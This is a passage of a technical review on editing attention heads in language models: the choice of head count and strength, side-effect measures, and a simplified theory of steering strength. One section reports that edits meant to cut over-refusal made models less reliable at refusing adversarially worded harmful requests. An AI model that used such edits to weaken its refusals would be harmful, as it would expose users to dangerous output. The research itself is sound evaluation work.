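# Editing attention heads in language models: how many heads, how strongly, and at what cost

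## How attention heads are edited, and the two settings involved

Attention-head editing changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Each time the model generates a word or part of a word, a program adds a fixed vector to the outputs of some of its attention heads, the units that move information between words. The two settings are the number of heads edited (K) and how far each one is pushed (α, the strength). Raising either can increase the intended effect, but it can also make answers vague, make the model worse at unrelated tasks or, at high enough values, reduce its output to repetition.

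Much of the later work starts from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method from the 2023 paper of the same name by Li, Patel and colleagues. In that paper, ITI raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an early chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its main score rewards answers that are both true and informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by declining to comment.

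### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector begins as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, and the outputs of attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only part of the layer that carries information from one position to another.

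As *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes it, an attention head multiplies the normalised residual-stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

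In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position and a head output holds 128, so something has to map the short vector into the long one. The layer does this with an output matrix, of which each head has its own slice. If $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $z_l^h$ the output of head $h$ in that layer and $W_l^h$ that head's slice, then

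$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_l^h z_l^h + m_l$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer and $m_l$ is the MLP's contribution. Most code lays the head outputs end to end and multiplies them by the whole matrix at once, with the same result. The sum is what makes heads convenient to edit. Each head contributes its own term, so a program can change one and leave the other 31 in the layer alone. The place to do it is just before the output matrix, where the head outputs sit side by side but still separate. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, attach their code there.

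### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

ITI starts from labelled examples. Li and colleagues rearranged TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and saved the output of every attention head at the last token.

They then fitted a probe to each head. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activations. Here it is $p(z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle w, z \rangle)$, where $z$ is the head output, $w$ is a learned vector of the same length, and $p(z)$ is the estimated probability that the answer is true. On pairs not used for fitting, many probes did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. ITI ranks the heads by this validation accuracy and edits the top K.

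Next comes the direction, the unit vector along which the edit moves the head output. ITI takes the mean output over true answers, $\mu_+$, subtracts the mean over false answers, $\mu_-$, and scales the difference to length one:

$$\theta_l^h = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

The probe's weight vector $w$ can be used as the editing direction instead of the difference of means. The two directions can differ when a head's outputs form elongated clouds, because the boundary that best separates two clouds need not be perpendicular to the line between their centres. Li and colleagues tested both directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. The difference of means reached 42.3% on TruthfulQA's combined score and the probe weights reached 34.8%, compared with 30.5% for the unedited model.

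A unit vector carries no scale, and heads differ in how widely their outputs vary. A fixed distance would therefore be a small change for one head and a large one for another, as Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, explain when they reuse this step. ITI gets round the problem by measuring $\sigma_l^h$, the standard deviation of a head's outputs along its own direction, and counting the shift in those units. The whole edit is then

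$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_l^h \left( z_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h \right) + m_l$$

with $\theta_l^h$ set to zero for every head outside the top K. The program applies it afresh at each generated token until the answer ends.

Nothing in the added term depends on the text. In each layer the edit amounts to one constant vector, the combined offset:

$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_l^h \sigma_l^h \theta_l^h$$

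Li and colleagues point out that one can store this vector in the model as a bias, so the edit adds almost no computation at run time. Under the formula, doubling α exactly doubles the combined offset in every layer, while the effect of doubling K varies because the new terms may point the same way as the old ones, partly cancel them, or fall in a layer that had no edit before.

Li and colleagues swept both settings and chose K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. The 48 heads are 4.7% of the model's 32 × 32 = 1,024. At this strength, the edit moves each selected head's output 15 standard deviations along its direction; for a head with σ = 0.2, the offset has length 3. If a head's outputs varied equally in all 128 dimensions, a typical output would lie about √128 ≈ 11 standard deviations from the mean. The edit moves the output further than that, and along a single axis. But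 distance alone does little harm. When Li and colleagues pushed heads 20 standard deviations in random directions, the TruthfulQA score (31.2%) and the model's prediction error on ordinary web text hardly changed.

The weak point of the procedure is that it ranks heads by probe accuracy, which shows that a label can be recovered from a head's output but not that the output influences what the model writes. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on Qwen3-8B for five simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase. Depending on the instruction, between 643 and 745 of the model's 1,152 heads reached perfect validation accuracy on 40 examples. ITI was to edit only 48 of them, so the way the code broke ties determined which ones. For the instruction to end every answer with a set sentence, 650 heads had perfect probes, but the edit worked on 0.0% of the test questions.

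Dutta and colleagues had similar trouble with mathematics when they edited the heads with the best probes. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from a little over 40% to 23.6%, although they used the probe weights as the direction, which may account for some of the loss. COMPASS keeps ITI's formula but ranks heads by attribution, which estimates how far each head's offset would shift the first generated token towards openings that tend to precede correct answers. Stöhr and colleagues rank heads by activation patching. They copy one head's output from a run on one image into a run on its mirror case, and measure how far this restores the first run's answer.

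### Other ways to edit a head

LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trains its offsets, whereas ITI computes them from averages. LoFiT first attaches a scaling factor to every number in every head's output and trains only those factors on at most 500 examples, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. It then selects the heads with the largest factors, drops the factors, and trains one offset vector for each selected head. When both methods edited 32 heads of Llama 2-7B, LoFiT scored 58.1% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and ITI scored 33.4%. Training also fixes the length of each LoFiT offset, so there is no α to choose afterwards.

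Stöhr and colleagues amplify a component that the head output already has. They work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and their edit is

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \langle z - \mu, v \rangle v$$

where $\mu$ is the head's mean output and $v$ is a unit direction that separates, say, "left" from "right". An output on the "left" side of the mean moves further left, one on the "right" side moves further right, and one at the mean stays where it is. That suits a task where the correct answer changes from question to question, whereas ITI pushes the same way every time. A rotation is another option. *Selective Steering* (2026) turns the activation within a plane so that its length stays the same, but does this to whole layers and not to single heads.

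One can also intervene earlier, inside the head. Torop and colleagues add vectors to the values or the queries. Because the attention weights sum to one, adding $\alpha v$ to every value adds exactly $\alpha v$ to the head output, so a value edit is an ITI-style shift with a direction computed elsewhere. A query edit works differently. Adding $\alpha q$ to the query multiplies the ratio between the attention weights on positions $i$ and $j$ by

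$$\exp\left( \frac{\alpha\, q \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the keys at those positions and $d$ is the length of the head output. Positions whose keys line up with $q$ gain weight at the expense of the rest. Adding one vector to all the keys changes nothing, since it cancels in the difference.

Other work alters the attention weights directly. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes adding a bias to the attention scores of 100 heads in a vision-language model, which redirects them to a chosen panel of a picture strip. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) applies a related edit to about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer, to favour the relevant parts of a program. These edits can only redistribute attention, and the extra attention often comes from somewhere other than intended. In *Inherited Heads*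 (2026), a study of audio models that track speakers, only 17% of the favoured segment's extra attention came from the competing segments. Most of the rest came in nearly equal parts from the prompt and from the attention sink, a position that absorbs surplus attention.

The crudest edit removes a head's contribution, and researchers use it mainly to find out which heads matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets each head to zero in turn, records how much the model's uncertainty changes over 300 fact-checking examples, and then steers the 100 heads with the largest changes. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, multiply the head's contribution by 0.001, which is nearly the same as setting it to zero. Stöhr and colleagues replace the head's output with its mean, because zero can be far outside the normal range, and any damage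 may then come more from the unusual input than from the missing head.

### Why strengths from different papers do not compare

α multiplies different things in different papers, so an edit with α = 15 in one is not necessarily 150 times stronger than an edit with α = 0.1 in another.

In ITI and COMPASS, α multiplies a unit direction scaled by σ, so it is measured in standard deviations. Torop and colleagues instead multiply the raw difference of means, without σ, so α = 1 moves the output by the full gap between the two classes. To convert between the two scales, you need the size of that gap in standard deviations. ITI's α of 15 corresponds to 30 on the raw scale if the gap is half a standard deviation, and to 7.5 if the gap is two standard deviations.

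Ma and colleagues use a formula similar to ITI's, including the factor σ, but do not scale the difference of means to length one. Their shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore α times the length of that difference. Doubling all of a head's activations would double ITI's offset but quadruple theirs. Their setting of α = 0.1 could produce a small or a large shift, depending on the length of the difference.

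In the amplifying edit of Stöhr and colleagues, setting α = 2.75 moves an output that is one standard deviation from the mean another 2.75 standard deviations away, and leaves an output at the mean unchanged. In the same paper, they also test the rule of Ma and colleagues at α = 0.1 for comparison, but the two α values are on unrelated scales.

The scales differ even more for edits to attention. *Gaze Heads* uses biases from 1 to 10,000, but a bias of 10 comes within 3 to 4 percentage points of the result at 10,000 because the function that turns scores into weights saturates. Torop and colleagues could edit queries three to eight times as strongly as values before they reached the limit of useful strength. Edits to the whole residual stream use yet another scale. Cai and colleagues set their strength as a ratio to the stream's own length and try values from 0.5 to 2.5. They warn that these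 values are not comparable with ITI's, which they test up to 20.

Edit strengths can be compared more fairly by dividing the length of the offset added to a head by that head's σ. This ratio is α for ITI and $\alpha \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert / \sigma$ for a raw difference of means. Edits with equal ratios can still be quite different. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Dutta and colleagues used α = 15.66, almost ITI's value, but edited only eight heads, all in the last layer. ITI selects its 48 heads from a ranking over the whole network, and the strongest probes are in the early and middle layers, so many later layers process the shift before the model produces a token.

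The share of heads edited also varies widely between papers. Stöhr and colleagues edited 1, 7 and 12 heads in models whose language parts have 272, 832 and 1,152, which is about 1% or less. Yin and colleagues edited 3%. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), which ranks heads by probe accuracy as ITI does, reports its best results on competition mathematics with about 38% of all heads edited. A default copied from one of these papers could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another task.

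Li and colleagues had no theory for the best values of K, the number of heads edited, and α, the strength of the edit. They left α to trial and error, reasoning that the right strength depends on whether a user cares more about avoiding false answers or getting helpful ones. Anyone applying such an edit has to find the K and α that give the gain they want with side effects they can accept.

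## Deciding which side effects to measure

People who design an edit usually already have a test for the gain, because they know which behaviour they want to change. Side effects are harder to test for because they can appear anywhere in the model's output. Researchers use about half a dozen measures, and each misses some side effects that another can detect.

### Truthfulness and informativeness

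TruthfulQA's main score, true*informative, already penalizes one side effect, uninformative answers. One language model is trained to label each answer as true or false and another to label it as informative or not, and the score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would score zero, because that reply makes no false claim but gives no information, so the model would be 100% truthful and 0% informative.

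Dividing the product by the truthfulness rate gives the implied informativeness rate. The table does this for the two chat models that Li and colleagues edited with ITI, both built on LLaMA-7B. Its last two columns, cross-entropy (CE) and KL divergence, measure how the edit changes the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Model | Truthful | True*informative | Implied informative | CE | KL |
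|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 99% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca + ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 98% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna + ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

The edit raised truthfulness by 34 points in Alpaca and 33 in Vicuna. But Vicuna's implied informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%, so the product of its truthfulness and informativeness rose by only 22.5 points. Alpaca lost less than two points of informativeness, and its product rose nearly as much as its truthfulness.

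People who checked LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which came from the edited model found that the automatic judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

The same loophole exists for any behaviour defined by the absence of something. An edit against toxic language gets a perfect score if the model writes nothing, and an edit against made-up citations gets one if the model stops citing. Each edit also needs a second measure, such as informativeness, that an empty answer would fail.

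### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. A program feeds the model a passage of $N$ tokens and records the probability it gives to each token $x_t$ that actually comes next:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $e^{\mathrm{CE}}$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. ITI raised perplexity on web text from about 14 to 29 for Vicuna and from about 13 to 19 for Alpaca.

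These figures are useful mainly for comparing the edited and unedited versions of one model. Before any edit, Alpaca and Vicuna both had higher cross-entropy than plain LLaMA-7B (2.16), although they did better on TruthfulQA.

A more serious gap is that the passage is fixed, so the model always predicts from clean human text. In use, it continues from its own tokens, and one bad token can lead to another. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, instead compute perplexity on the model's own responses to everyday instructions. That covers generation, but a response stuck in a loop can still get a good perplexity because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

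KL divergence compares the edited model with the unedited one directly. At each position in a text, both models give a probability to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{edited}}(v)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(v)}{p_{\text{unedited}}(v)}$$

averaged over positions. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. Cross-entropy depends only on the token that actually came next, whereas KL also picks up probability moving among all the others. Vicuna's KL of 1.41 is large. Since $e^{1.41} \approx 4$, a token sampled from the edited model is typically about four times as likely under that model as under the original. For Alpaca the factor is a little under two.

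A high KL is not necessarily bad, because the intended gain is also a change in what the model predicts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows that edits with the same KL can produce very different gains. Raj used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes the average difference between a model's activations for two opposite answers and adds it to the residual stream at one layer. Raj compared 109 of these edits with random edits scaled to cause the same KL on prompts about other behaviours. The CAA edits moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the random edits barely moved it. KL therefore works best on text unrelated to the target behaviour, where any change is unwanted.

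### Repetition and collapse

Strong edits often make a model repeat itself. The usual check counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. One common repetition rate is the share of n-grams in an output that appeared earlier in the same output.

A collapse rate is the share of outputs that fail a yes-or-no test. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, count an output as collapsed if its most frequent 5-gram repeats more than twice. Their edit rescales the value vectors in some attention heads so that the model follows a system instruction over a conflicting request from the user. Editing every head instead of a selected set looked better on instruction following alone, which rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, but it also raised the collapse rate from 0.02% to 0.29%.

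Counting repeats misses nonsense that isn't repetitive, and it can wrongly flag a song lyric or a block of code. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore also measures token entropy, which falls when the output narrows to a few tokens. Srivastav's edits switch the language a model writes in by adding a direction to the residual stream. In the late layers of Qwen3.5-2B, strong edits from Chinese to English caused both heavy repetition and a sharp fall in entropy. With edits from English to Chinese, the output could become highly repetitive without the same fall in entropy.

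Outputs also need to be long enough for loops to develop. Srivastav's stopped at 40 tokens, which leaves little room for that. Raj allowed about 2,000 tokens and reran unfinished responses with a limit of 4,096. Each prompt had a set of three responses, one from the unedited model and one for each direction of the edit. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one response still had not ended, and Raj removed those sets before scoring the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the average scores then describe only responses that finish. For someone deciding whether to use an edit, a response that never ends should count as a collapse.

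Collapse can also be too rare for a small test to detect. If none of 300 outputs collapse, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. A test needs about 1,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one collapse at the 0.29% rate Zeng and colleagues found.

### Fluency and relevance

Researchers usually ask another language model to rate whether an answer reads well and addresses the question. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses two ratings from 0 to 2, one for fluency (grammar and sense) and one for relevance (whether the answer engages with the question, correctly or not).

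A fluency score can miss a loss of relevance. In one test, the model had to sound sad while explaining how it defines art. One method pushed the model's attention towards the instruction, and at a high setting the model wrote about its deep sadness and never discussed art. The judge gave that answer 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance. Guardieiro and colleagues required an average fluency of at least 1 when they tuned each method, so an answer like this one would meet their threshold.

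Ratings of this kind can reveal large side effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 with activation steering toward a trait, and about 88 with a prompt asking for the trait. Relevance to the topic was also lower with steering.

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings helps show how far to trust it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) made this comparison on 180 responses and found a correlation of 0.93 between its panel of judge models and the human scores. Raj made no such check. Automatic similarity scores are a weaker substitute for a judge. Srivastav compared edited and unedited responses using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in a language model's internal representation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with a blinded judge's ratings, and a response could score as close to the original while changing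 an important fact.

Answer length is also useful to record. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B's normal answers to prompts about compassion ran to several hundred tokens, while the steered ones were far shorter. The comparison uses the first 50 tokens of each answer, because averages over whole answers of such different lengths would be misleading.

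### Scores on unrelated tasks

The most familiar check is to run standard benchmarks before and after the edit. Li and colleagues edited LLaMA-7B using the heads, directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA, and its scores on three other question sets all rose.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B + ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (queries to Google) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 89.6% | 91.1% |
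| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 35.7% | 40.2% |

This was encouraging in 2023, but it is weak evidence that the edit is harmless. All three benchmarks test factual knowledge, which an edit for truthfulness might well improve, and none required the model to write anything. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement on MMLU to the similarity between its questions and TruthfulQA's. On Natural Questions, the model had to prefer the right answer to one plausible false answer written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. The edit raised LLaMA-7B's score from just below 50% to just above it.

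In later studies, the measured side effects depend heavily on the benchmark, so relying on a single one can mislead. Raj tuned CAA edits on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and rejected any setting that might lower scores by more than three percentage points on MMLU or on two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The remaining edits still lowered scores by 10 points on average on GSM8K, school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. Zeng and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with a blunt version of their edit, which reduces the influence of the user's whole message. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5 points on MMLU but only about 2 each on IFEval, which tests whether the model obeys formatting instructions, and BBH, which consists of reasoning puzzles.

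Small tests also make individual results less reliable. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each one is worth 1.6 points. In 42 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, chance could explain the change. The average drop is more reliable than any single result.

The most detailed recent figures for edits to individual heads come from Stöhr and colleagues, who tried to improve models' answers about left and right, above and below, and front and behind. They also tested the edited models on general questions about images, taken from POPE, which covers whether an object is in the picture, and from GQA and VQAv2, which cover a wider range. They left out questions about spatial relations, so the edits were not expected to improve the answers. The table gives changes in F1, which combines precision and recall, in percentage points.

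| Model | Gain on spatial questions | POPE | GQA | VQAv2 | Largest loss in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | +7.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +2.0 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Ministral3-3B | +6.3 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −4.0 |

Stöhr and colleagues' conclusion that the edit does not harm general performance is fair for Gemma. For InternVL, however, the average loss on GQA is nearly as large as the average gain on the spatial questions. That gain is small partly because the model already answered most of the spatial questions correctly. The worst cases also matter, because a user applies only one version of the edit and may not get the average result.

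### Edits that barely act

An edit can pass all of these tests by doing almost nothing. Stöhr and colleagues compared their method with an additive edit at α = 0.1. The additive edit changed accuracy and F1 on the general questions by at most half a point, a better result than their own method's. But it lowered average F1 on the spatial questions by 0.4 points for Gemma and 0.2 for the other two models. They say that it "trivially" does no harm. They had kept it weak because higher strengths lowered accuracy for most combinations of model and dataset.

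The same thing happens less obviously when both edits work. Li and colleagues tested two directions for ITI, and the KL was 0.06 with the probe's weights and 0.27 with the difference of means. Judged by KL alone, the probe direction looks less than a quarter as disruptive, but it also raised true*informative only about a third as much.

A fair comparison of two edits either sets them to produce the same gain and compares their side effects, or allows both the same level of side effects and compares their gains. If an edit cannot reach the required gain at any setting, its low side effects are irrelevant.

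### Why multiple-choice scores can stay level

Many benchmarks score a model on the probabilities it gives to a few fixed options, not on an answer it writes. A question counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. Raj's behaviour score is similar, but it uses two options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose an unedited model gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens. After a strong edit, A has 0.02, B has 0.01, and 0.97 goes to tokens that make no sense as an answer. If the probabilities of A and B are rescaled to sum to 1, A gets two thirds in both cases and is still the higher-scoring option. But if the edited model wrote its answer, it would almost always produce nonsense. Errors can also build up during writing, because the program applies the edit at every token and each mistake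 becomes part of the model's input.

Li and colleagues compared editing whole heads with spreading the same number of edits over individual numbers picked from all the heads. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA was almost the same, at 28.8% for whole heads and 28.7% for scattered numbers. But the scattered edits raised cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 4.01 (perplexity from about 9 to 55), while editing whole heads raised it only to 2.41. Implied informativeness was 71% with scattered edits and 94% with whole heads.

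Srivastav tested free-form answers directly by having Qwen3.5-2B write out its reasoning and final choice for 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. The edit was meant to make the model reason in Chinese.

| Condition | Correct | Gave a valid answer | Reasoned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Asked for Chinese in the prompt | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate edit | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
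| Strong edit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the moderate edit, 92.5% of the model's valid answers were correct, about the same as without any edit. Most of the loss came from answers in an unusable form. This still matters to the user, but it needs a different fix than lost knowledge, so it makes sense to report the two separately. The strong edit scored perfectly on its intended effect but produced no usable answers.

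Multiple-choice tests can also misjudge the gain. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* examines published CAA directions for two models. The refusal direction produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but none in free answers (−0.13, within the margin of error). The direction for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, produced no gain on multiple choice but a clear one in free answers (+1.11). Raj's results for refusal are similar. In free answers, the edit meant to increase refusals slightly lowered the score, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4. For hallucination, pushing in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, although one of the edits was meant to lower it.

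This also limits what we can conclude from the results of Stöhr and colleagues, because all of their general questions had yes or no answers and they scored the model's preference between the two words. We don't know whether the edited models can still write a sensible description of a picture.

### Refusals and other behaviours

An edit meant for one behaviour can change others that no benchmark covers. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9. Many of the changes occurred together, with answers becoming either longer and more explanatory or shorter. Steering in random directions changed the judged scores by only about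 0.007, so judging noise does not explain the pattern.

Safety needs a separate test because the usual checks can miss a change in it. Goyal and Daumé edited four chat models so that they would stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The edits mostly preserved general ability and refusal of plainly harmful requests. But all four models became less reliable at refusing harmful requests in adversarial wording, meant to get past the model's safeguards, even when the data used to build the edit included examples of correct refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports the same contrast for edits aimed at a range of other behaviours, with modest shifts on plainly harmful requests and larger ones under adversarial wording. Goyal and Daumé edited whole layers, so editing only a few heads may have a smaller effect, but this needs to be measured.

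Safety scores can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues noticed that theirs could rise at extreme settings only because the output had degenerated into gibberish, which contains nothing harmful. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with a collapse rate, the share of outputs that have degenerated.

They also applied the edit where it had nothing to fix, a test that is easy to copy. Their method is for conflicts between the system's instructions and the user's, so ideally it should change nothing when the two agree. The average score fell by only 2 points, from 55.6 to 53.6, but two of the safety categories fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. The equivalent test for a truthfulness edit would use questions that the model already answers truthfully and well.

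### What to fix before a sweep

A sweep tries many combinations of K and α, and with enough measures to choose from, almost any combination will look good on one of them. It is safer to write down the measures, the prompts, the judge's instructions and the largest acceptable loss on each before seeing any results. The unedited model should go through the same tests, and so should an edit of equal strength in a random direction, which shows how much of a change comes from disturbance alone. A minimal set would be:

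1. The gain, measured on answers the model writes itself, along with a partner score that an empty or evasive answer would fail.
2. KL divergence and cross-entropy on a fixed sample of ordinary text. Neither requires the model to generate anything, so they are cheap enough to run at every setting.
3. The collapse rate at the answer length people will actually use, with unfinished answers counted as collapses, and the average length of the answers.
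4. Separate ratings for fluency and relevance, with a person checking a sample of them.
5. Two unrelated benchmarks: one multiple-choice test of knowledge, and one, such as GSM8K, where the model has to write out its work. The second should report invalid answers separately from wrong ones. Raj used about 1,500 questions for each multiple-choice test when choosing settings, which keeps the sampling error on a score to about one point.
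6. Refusal rates on harmless requests, plainly harmful ones and adversarially worded ones.

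## Predicting how gain and damage grow with strength

A sweep over strengths is easier to plan and interpret if you know roughly what curves to expect. By 2024 researchers had seen that as the strength α grows, the intended effect rises and then levels off, while the damage grows slowly at first and then faster. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) fitted the effect with tanh(α), which is S-shaped, and the damage, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, with α². These formulas were chosen because they matched the data from experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral models. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives both curves from a simplified language model and shows where each one stops being accurate.

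### A language model reduced to two steps

Their model looks up a vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$, the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model has no layers, attention heads or normalisation steps, and training can set each $h_j$ to any value. They reason that a large enough network can produce whatever vector is needed.

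The training data are also simplified, with every token belonging to exactly one concept and every context containing tokens from a single concept. For example, if the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, "aab" is a lowercase context. A token $z$ has probability $a_z$ after a context of its own concept and a lower probability $b_z$ after any other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning the model's probabilities exactly match those in the data. They acknowledge that real text mixes concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

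The edit replaces $h_j$ with $h_j + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the average vector over a set $P$ of contexts from the target concept, minus the average over an equally large set $N$ from outside it. ITI also uses a difference of means but scales it to length one, whereas $v$ is left unscaled.

Since $W$ acts linearly, the effect on each token has an exact formula:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c_j) = \frac{p(z \mid c_j)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c_j)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

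$M(z)$, the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability over the contexts in $P$ minus its average over those in $N$. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The edit therefore multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model sound joyful, and only four tokens can come next. The starting probabilities and values of $M$ below are invented, and the rest is calculated from the formula.

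| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1.6 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 85.8% |
| happy | 2 | 9.0% | 13.7% | 55.1% | 14.1% |
| fine | 0 | 50.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% | under 0.1% |
| sad | −1 | 40.0% | 33.4% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet a strong edit makes it less likely again. The reason is that a token's probability changes at the rate

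$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left( M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha \right)$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average keeps rising, because the edit keeps moving probability to tokens with a high $M$. It starts at −0.19 in the example, reaches 0 at about α = 0.2, where "fine" peaks, and reaches 2 at about α = 1.6, where "happy" peaks. "Ecstatic" has the highest $M$, so the average never overtakes it. "Sad" has the lowest and only falls.

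Off-target tokens peak in probability at a lower strength than target tokens because their $M$ is lower. This leaves a range of strengths in which the edit favours the target concept but several words are still likely. Past that range, nearly all the probability goes to one or two tokens, and the model starts to repeat them. The range depends on the prompt because each prompt gives the tokens different starting probabilities.

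### The target concept follows an S-curve

The probability of the target concept as a whole, $F$, is the sum over its tokens. In the example it goes from 10% to 16%, 85% and almost 100%. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = F(1-F)\left( \bar{M}_{\text{target}} - \bar{M}_{\text{other}} \right)$$

where the two averages are over the tokens inside and outside the concept. The difference between them is always positive, so in this model a stronger edit never makes the target concept less likely, even after some of its words have begun to fade. The factor $F(1-F)$ is close to zero when $F$ is near 0 or 1, which makes the curve flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

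*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same S-shape for steering a model towards a persona. The logarithm of $F/(1-F)$ was nearly linear in the steering strength, as it would be if the difference between the two averages stayed constant.

If the model already shows a behaviour half the time, $F(1-F)$ is 0.25, but if it shows it 1% of the time, $F(1-F)$ is only 0.0099. With the same difference between the averages, the first small increase in α has about 25 times less effect at 1% than at 50%. So an edit for a rare behaviour can look useless at low strengths and still work well at higher ones.

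Concepts other than the target can fall steadily, or they can rise at first. If a concept includes none of the tokens with the highest or lowest $M$, its probability falls to zero at both extremes of α. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in their theorem corresponds to zero.)

### Cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength

For small α, the increase in cross-entropy on the training data is

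$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big)\, \alpha^2 + o(\alpha^2)$$

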